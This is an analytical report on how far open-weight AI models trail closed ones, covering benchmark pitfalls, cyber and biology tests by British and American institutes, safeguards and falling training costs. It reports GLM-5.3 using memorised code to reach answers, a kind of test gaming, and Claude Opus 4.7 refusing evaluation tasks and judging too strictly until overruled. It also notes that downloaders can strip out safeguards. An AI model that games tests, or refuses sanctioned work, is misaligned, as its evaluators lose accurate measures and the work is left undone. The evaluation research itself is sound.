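| Raschka, Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 for K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo | Backward, on a fixed day |

Estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates, and a backward lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. On Epoch AI's scores, the best open models in mid-April 2026 were still below GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April but did not reach Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. If near-ties don't count as catching up, the lag fell that day from more than eight months to about five.

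For the same reason, the average lag is longer when measured every day than when measured only on release days. If the best open model changes every two months, the daily average is about one month longer.

When a test becomes too easy, or saturated, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. In the ECI formula, with the slope *a* set to 1, a model two units above a test's difficulty should score 88%. The next unit of ability adds seven percentage points, and the one after that adds only three. An open model can therefore score within a point or two of a much better closed model, and a reader who treats this as a tie will date the open model's catch-up too early.

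A test can also be too hard to rank weaker models reliably. The Intelligence Index now consists of tests that models from 2023 can barely do, so the order of those models is partly luck. yaroslavvb had to remove the small model Solar Mini because the index ranked it above Llama 2 and other models that were clearly stronger at the time.

**Effort settings.** Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.0 with reasoning turned off and at 142.4 when it could reason with up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). That gap equals about three months of progress at the frontier. Comparing an open model at its highest setting with a closed model at a low one could therefore remove most of the measured lag.

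**Thresholds.** Small differences in score can also change the lag by months when the frontier has been moving slowly. Several closed models scored close to 150 on the ECI between August and November 2025, so an open model just below that level could appear to trail by three months more than one just above it. The 17-benchmark comparison spreads this risk over many thresholds, but its makers had to decide which ones to keep. They rejected a lag if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the makers overruled it where they thought it was too strict.

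The estimated lag for a single model can differ by months depending on the mix of tests used. For DeepSeek V3, yaroslavvb finds a lag of 9.8 months, counting from Claude 3 Opus, while SemiAnalysis gives seven months, counting from GPT-4o. On the October 2025 version of the ECI, the first closed model to score above V3 was o1-mini, which came out three and a half months before V3.

### Are closed models more robust?

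In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that an open and a closed model with the same score are often not equally useful. He says closed models tend to be more robust, meaning that they better handle requests unlike those in the tests. He expects this to matter most for office workers who use a model as an assistant for new kinds of problems every day. Repetitive, automated jobs suit open models better because a company can check beforehand that the model does that one job well.

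Lambert's explanation, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), depends largely on which practice environments developers can buy. Models now learn much of their skill by practising in simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a software project with tests that check the model's changes. He says leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. The followers can then do well on any skill that an established benchmark measures. They have less to practise on in fields such as law and accounting, where data are harder to get. Lambert thinks copying closed models' answers also helps, but that people give it too much credit.

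The private tests are the best evidence for his view. He says open models are very far behind on WeirdML and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. He also finds that open models handle long documents and conversations less well, so he has to restart them more often during a task. SemiAnalysis staff likewise preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even after Kimi K3 had outscored it.

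But that preference is hard to interpret. SemiAnalysis attributes it partly to Claude Code, the programming tool Anthropic built around its models, and an open model in an equally good tool might have done better. Closed models can also be less useful than their scores suggest. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the firm's tests without being better to use, and Lambert points out that Gemini 3 scored very well but hardly anyone chose it for agentic work. He also says that open models do better than expected on many lesser-known benchmarks, which would be surprising if their developers had trained only for the famous ones.

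Tests based on real jobs could settle more of this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. This confirms that benchmark scores overstate how well even the best closed models do at work. Researchers would need to run the same kind of test on a range of open models to find out whether their scores overstate it more. The exercise covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is probably too few to measure a lag in months.

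For now, closed models are probably more capable than open-weight models with the same public scores. The private tests suggest this difference amounts to around four months, perhaps less after allowing for leaked questions and faulty hosting. The difference could be larger in ordinary work, but the evidence there is mostly the impressions of a few heavy users.

### The trend since 2023

The lag clearly shrank between 2023 and mid-2024. At the start of that period, open models were more than a year behind GPT-4, and by the end Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on the ECI. OpenAI's reasoning models then reopened the gap, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowed it in January 2025.

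Sources differ on what happened next. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew until at least the spring of 2026, on both public and private tests. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, a month before R1's release, and later settled between two and three and a half months.

The long lag is for DeepSeek V3 and the short one is for R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 to reason at length. The current Intelligence Index consists of hard problems that such reasoning helps solve, so V3 scores like an older model. A chart will therefore show open models catching up if it starts with V3, but may show them falling behind if it starts with R1.

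Raschka's release-day figures show no clear trend either. The lag rose from Llama 3.1 405B to R1, then fell to 95 days for Kimi K3 and further for K3.1 Pro. Ergo was 175 days behind, but it was never the best open model, so its lag is better evidence about American developers than about the trend.

Lambert's own estimates have also varied. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, and calls it remarkable that the gap stayed so stable despite their much smaller budgets. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at 3 to 5 months, down from a debated 6 to 9, and said K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. Lambert had expected closed models to pull further ahead starting in the second half of 2025, because their developers had far more computing power, and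 was surprised that they hadn't.

The lag therefore appears to have fallen sharply before 2025 and to have fluctuated since then, usually between two and six months on public tests, without narrowing steadily. K3 and K3.1 Pro brought open models closer in the second half of 2026, but two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody has repeated the 17-benchmark comparison to see whether the lag on private tests fell too.

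The best argument that the gap will keep narrowing comes from the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a group that measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks a model finishes half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. But that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A few new closed models could easily change their rate, though, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, where open developers have the most material to train on.

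## Tests of cyber and biological capability

A general index can hide how far open-weight models trail at a particular skill. In November 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had just released. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and came within about three percentage points of it on graduate-level science questions. But on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old.

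Governments measure hacking and biology separately from other AI capabilities because misuse of these skills can hurt people who have never used an AI model. A hospital securing its network needs to know how long it has before attackers can download a model able to break in, and a lag averaged over essays and algebra is a poor estimate of that time. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of the lag for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

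According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its reports therefore usually measure how far China trails the United States. In the first half of 2026, that gap was nearly the same as the lag between open and closed models, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

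### How the two institutes test a model

AISI gives models two kinds of hacking test. The first is a set of narrow tasks that each need one or two skills, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of these tasks in the July study and rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

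The second kind of test uses a simulated company network, which AISI calls a cyber range. The model starts just inside the network and has to carry out a long attack without human help. In a range called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI runs each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and records how many steps it completes.

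CAISI relies more on benchmarks, which it combines into one score with a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch AI's index. As with chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's spring 2026 tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI then finds the older American model with the closest score to the open-weight model's and counts the months between the two releases.

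CAISI downloads an open model's weights and runs them on its own servers. It also repeats some of the developer's published tests, which helps catch hosting errors that can make open models look worse than they are. For its 2026 capability tests of the leading American models, CAISI had the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off so that blocked requests would not count as a lack of skill.

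### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

AISI tested two open-weight models for its July study. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even at release. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but understates V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network.

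This lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This is probably the best evidence that the lag for hacking shrank, because AISI made both measurements. But AISI has published little about the earlier tests, and the newer figure comes from only two models.

Both models trailed further on the long attack than on the short tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern across three sets of tests, with the model strongest on self-contained technical problems. AISI gives less weight to the network results, since it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

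AISI's test networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, because nobody is watching for intruders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This affects open and closed models alike, so it is a bigger problem for predicting real attacks than for measuring the lag between them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

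A more serious limit is that these estimates only measure how long open models took to match past closed models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and neither open model had come close to them by July. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with V4 Pro, although extra attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on narrow tasks that both solved every time.

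These comparisons make open models look especially cheap because the closed models in them are large and expensive. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model with a similar overall score. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### CAISI's results and the private tests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time as AISI and reached a very similar conclusion about hacking, which is reassuring because the two institutes used different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again a lag of four months. Across all subjects, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while the reverse was true of Kimi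 K2 Thinking.

GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models. It solved 39.3% of 285 difficult security puzzles, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how much control the model can gain through each one. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on this test and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

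The gap also depended on whether the questions were public. On GPQA, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, no better than GPT-5.4 mini, and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

Part of this contrast is unrelated to PortBench being private, because GPQA is nearly saturated for both models and tests science rather than programming. SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, is a fairer comparison with PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on it and Mythos Preview 89.6%. Mythos Preview's odds of solving a task were nearly three times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and more than five times on PortBench. A wider gap on the private test would be expected if Z.ai had trained its model with the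 public test in mind, but rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, may simply be harder for a weaker model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag varied even more with the choice of tests. By the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, the security puzzles and a partly private set of visual reasoning problems. On the visual reasoning problems, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. However, the eight-month estimate covers five subjects, so it does not measure the lag in hacking alone.

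Two private security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had reported better results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. They found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the government results, because finding a flaw and building a working attack on it are different skills. Z.ai's own scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, as reported by eWeek, put it slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 to 83.8) but well behind at building attacks (54.4 to 78.0).

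### First success and reliable success

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore covers little more than The Last Ones and ExploitBench.

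| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model achieved the most severe outcome, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

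The lag for K3 depends on which result is compared. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April. K3, whose weights were released on 27 July, also completed it, so open models took less than four months to match that first success. If the standard is success in at least six out of ten attempts, K3 fell far short, and open models had not yet caught up. The same was true of the most severe outcome on ExploitBench.

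The date of a first success also depends on luck. A model that completes the network one time in ten, on average, has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers would then report no success from an equally capable model. After ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. Testers who allow more attempts will tend to record a first success earlier.

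An attacker who can retry freely may need only an occasional success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders, who may lock the attacker out. A first success therefore shows when a capability becomes possible for a patient attacker with an easy target. Reliable success is a better guide to what an ordinary attacker can expect.

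### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

The next strong open-weight hacking model was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August. On 16 October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for cybersecurity.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggested a shorter wait in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete attacks on its own. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial interest in how people saw GLM-5.3, but tests by two governments partly support its view.

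One of those tests at first gave the opposite result. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British one, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and gave it only 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 scored by its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute then found from its records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it. On the second run, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute could not say which of the three changes had mattered most.

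In the second run, GLM-5.3 reached the top severity level on eight flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points, 52% of the maximum. CAISI measured about 9.8 points, or 61%, but it kept the best of three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's July tests. The set-ups differed too much for an exact ranking, but GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were probably close on this benchmark.

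The most likely reason Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is longer is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at what ExploitBench measures. The benchmark also uses flaws that are already public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Open models usually come out some months after the closed models they match, which gives their developers more time to collect such material and could make the lag look shorter than it is.

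Irregular found direct signs of memorised material in another test of GLM-5.3, in which researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory had helped it in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well, so it is hard to tell how much memorisation distorts the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

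Memory is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's results on Irregular's longer attacks in simulated networks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. But the count requires only one success per scenario, and Pogorelec doesn't say how many scenarios GPT-5.2 completed.

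Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on current software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The experiment shows that the model's ability extends beyond benchmarks to a browser people use. It is not evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws, because Mozilla already knew about the ones it exploited.

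An earlier estimate covers a wider set of tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, measured how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks models could complete. Using 291 tasks, it found open models about 5.7 months behind the best models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The length of task the best models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could complete tasks about half as long. However, the token limit can matter more than half a year of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when Lyptus let it use five times as many tokens.

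| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Best closed models | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Several, to early 2026 | Trend in closed models | 5.7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 |
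| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI and CAISI, first completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | Under 4 |
| Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 |

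Most of the 2026 estimates of the lag fall between four and seven months, and they do not get steadily shorter during the year. The estimated lag varies about as much with the choice of test as with the choice of model. For GLM-5.2, the lags estimated from AISI's two tests differ by nearly three months.

### Safeguards and the lag for a malicious user

These figures mostly compare what models can do, rather than what a malicious user can get them to do. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests. Open-weight models have much weaker safeguards, which AISI found barely hindered its tests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but neither it nor Kimi K3 refused to work on ExploitBench tasks. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards.

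Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block may therefore get their first real chance to use a capability when an open-weight model that has it is released, even if paying customers have had a better model for months. Defenders may have until that release to prepare.

Refusals can also prevent a full measurement of capability. The nonprofit SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, which refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it, so at least the hacking comparison between the two models must be incomplete. SaferAI still judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on a TechCrunch article.

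### Biology

SaferAI's "few months" is also the most direct estimate of the lag in biology, but the evidence behind it is far weaker than the evidence on hacking. It covers only one open-weight model, and The Next Web reports neither the scores nor a more exact number of months. For hacking, several institutes have tested a series of models on dozens or hundreds of tasks, and their results can be checked against each other.

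CAISI has tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were accurate, so a model could score highly with long but useless advice. The results are therefore evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but provide almost none about its skill in biology.

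General science tests are a rough substitute for tests of biological capability. GLM-5.2 was within two points of Mythos Preview on GPQA, and scored 74.5% to Mythos Preview's 83.0% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science problems. Both tests mix biology with physics and chemistry. GPQA is multiple-choice and FrontierScience needs only short answers, so neither involves laboratory work. Someone trying to do harm would also need practical laboratory skills, which a model may or may not be able to teach.

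Biological ability is harder to test than cyber ability, which is probably part of the reason the evidence is thin. A computer can run an attack program and check within seconds whether it worked. To check a laboratory procedure, researchers need experts, equipment and time, and they cannot safely run the most dangerous procedures at all.

AISI says that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, and the lag in biology could easily differ from the lag in hacking. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking within about two months by training it further on tasks that a computer can mark. Biology has fewer such tasks, which might make the lag longer, but much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use, which might make it shorter.

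## Falling costs and models of catch-up

Benchmark comparisons and government tests can only show when open models matched closed ones in the past. Whether future open models will catch up faster or slower depends on how quickly an old capability gets cheaper to reproduce, and on whether followers gain more from this than leaders do.

### The cost of building the same capability again

Matching last year's best model costs less than building it did, because chips now do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms need less arithmetic to reach the same level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company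 Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, it follows a simple formula:

cost(t) = initial cost / g^t

Here t is the number of years and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The savings from chips and algorithms multiply, so if each year chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar and algorithms need 2.8 times less arithmetic, g is about 3.9. In the ImageNet example g is 3.8, and in the GPT-3 example it is 3.2.

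If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a training run that costs $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost, can be matched for $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four. How soon a smaller developer can afford it depends heavily on g.

| g, per year | Years until a $100 million run costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
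|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The formula covers only the computing for a successful run. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

The hardware part of g is fairly uncontroversial. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Estimates of the algorithmic part vary far more.

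For some time the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on hundreds of models to estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues, also citing 2024 research, give a range of two- to sixfold a year.

The later LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* produced much higher estimates. For models released from 2023 to 2025, it tracked the smallest amount of training compute used so far to reach each level on the Artificial Analysis index. That amount fell 16-fold a year for the median level and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

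The 2024 estimate covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimate also includes gains from post-training and from learning from another model's outputs. It measures how cheaply a follower can reproduce an existing capability, which is more relevant to the lag.

But the later estimate is shaky. Results for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. Excluding Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which were thought to have used computing wastefully, cut the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. A critic in the comments objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, and that reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and gave a forecast that implied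 about 13-fold over the next year. The post's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to turn small samples into yearly rates. If one model needs a fifth of the computing of another that came out a month earlier, carelessly compounding that gain over a year gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns of this error and finds a very wide range of rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still found estimates of efficiency progress that differed by a factor of ten.

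Uncertainty about how quickly the computing needed for a given capability falls also affects regulation. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, points out that governments would have to keep lowering such a threshold. If the requirement falls 2.8-fold a year, a model could reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing after 2.2 years. At 16-fold a year, it would take ten months.

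### Whether small developers get the same gains

A yearly factor is useful for predicting catch-up only if it applies to followers as well as leaders. *Algorithmic progress in language models* judged that newer methods help only negligibly more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concluded the opposite.

The researchers trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much extra computing the older versions needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern components cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from switching from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to transformers (the design behind today's language models). Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested raised the total to about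 76, far below 22,000.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, it rose from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and they extrapolated this trend to 352-fold for the large runs of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. For a very small run, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than chips did.

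The 352-fold figure is extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which has mattered a great deal since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because companies were building ever larger ones and developed methods to suit them. If so, researchers who worked on small runs might find more savings for runs of that size.

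The dispute probably matters less than it seems for the lag between open and closed models, because the leading open-weight developers are big enough to benefit from methods that favour scale. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 300 times the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues used in their extrapolation. A university group or a hobbyist may be too small to benefit, and their training costs could fall much more slowly than the headline rates.

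### The cost of use

A developer pays to train a model once, but each answer the model generates also costs money. People who download its weights don't pay for training, so the cost of running the model determines how many people can afford a capability that is already openly available.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

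In Epoch AI's main example, the price fell far faster than this average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competition brings the price down. Some of the fall would therefore come from lower profit margins rather than cheaper computing. A reader, Nils Lehr, added that AI companies have been running at a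 loss, so investors may be subsidising users.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall in prices, five- to tenfold a year, and attributes roughly threefold of it to better algorithms. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure. It uses posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and finds that, adjusted for quality, prices only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task, which offset the lower price per token.

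Zhu's figures and Epoch AI's can both be right, because Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman looks only for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A company that keeps switching to the newest reasoning model may see no savings, even as last year's performance becomes almost free. The cheapest model's price is the better guide to how an existing capability spreads, but the 13-fold figure is imprecise. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly price change moved by more than half its original size.

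### Why the leader can stay ahead

Cheaper training helps every AI developer, including the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the developer with the largest budget can surpass the best previous performance.

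Suppose three developers can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a training run, and g is 3 for all of them. If a capability costs $100 million today, the richest developer can afford it now, the middle one in 2.1 years and the poorest in 4.2 years. By then, the richest developer's $100 million will buy a model that would cost about $10 billion today. All three will have the original capability, but the middle developer will still be 2.1 years behind the leader and will stay there as long as the budgets and g don't change.

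With fixed budgets, the lag in years is ln(R) / ln(g), where R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's and g is the factor by which the cost of reaching a given capability falls each year. Faster progress shortens the lag but cannot remove it while the leader spends more.

Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways the real world departs from this picture. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better and followers catch up. In trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a tiny advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot.

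Leaders have also increased their budgets much faster than others, and they now keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. The simple version of the model also assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. A single open-weight release makes that assumption false, because developers with small budgets can then use a model they could not have afforded to train.

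### Do cheap models converge with the frontier?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a leader's advantage will fade even if its budget grows exponentially. Their "meek" models are ones that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. The argument rests on a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's training compute, C, to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

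loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute (C) removes about 30% of the remaining distance to that limit, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

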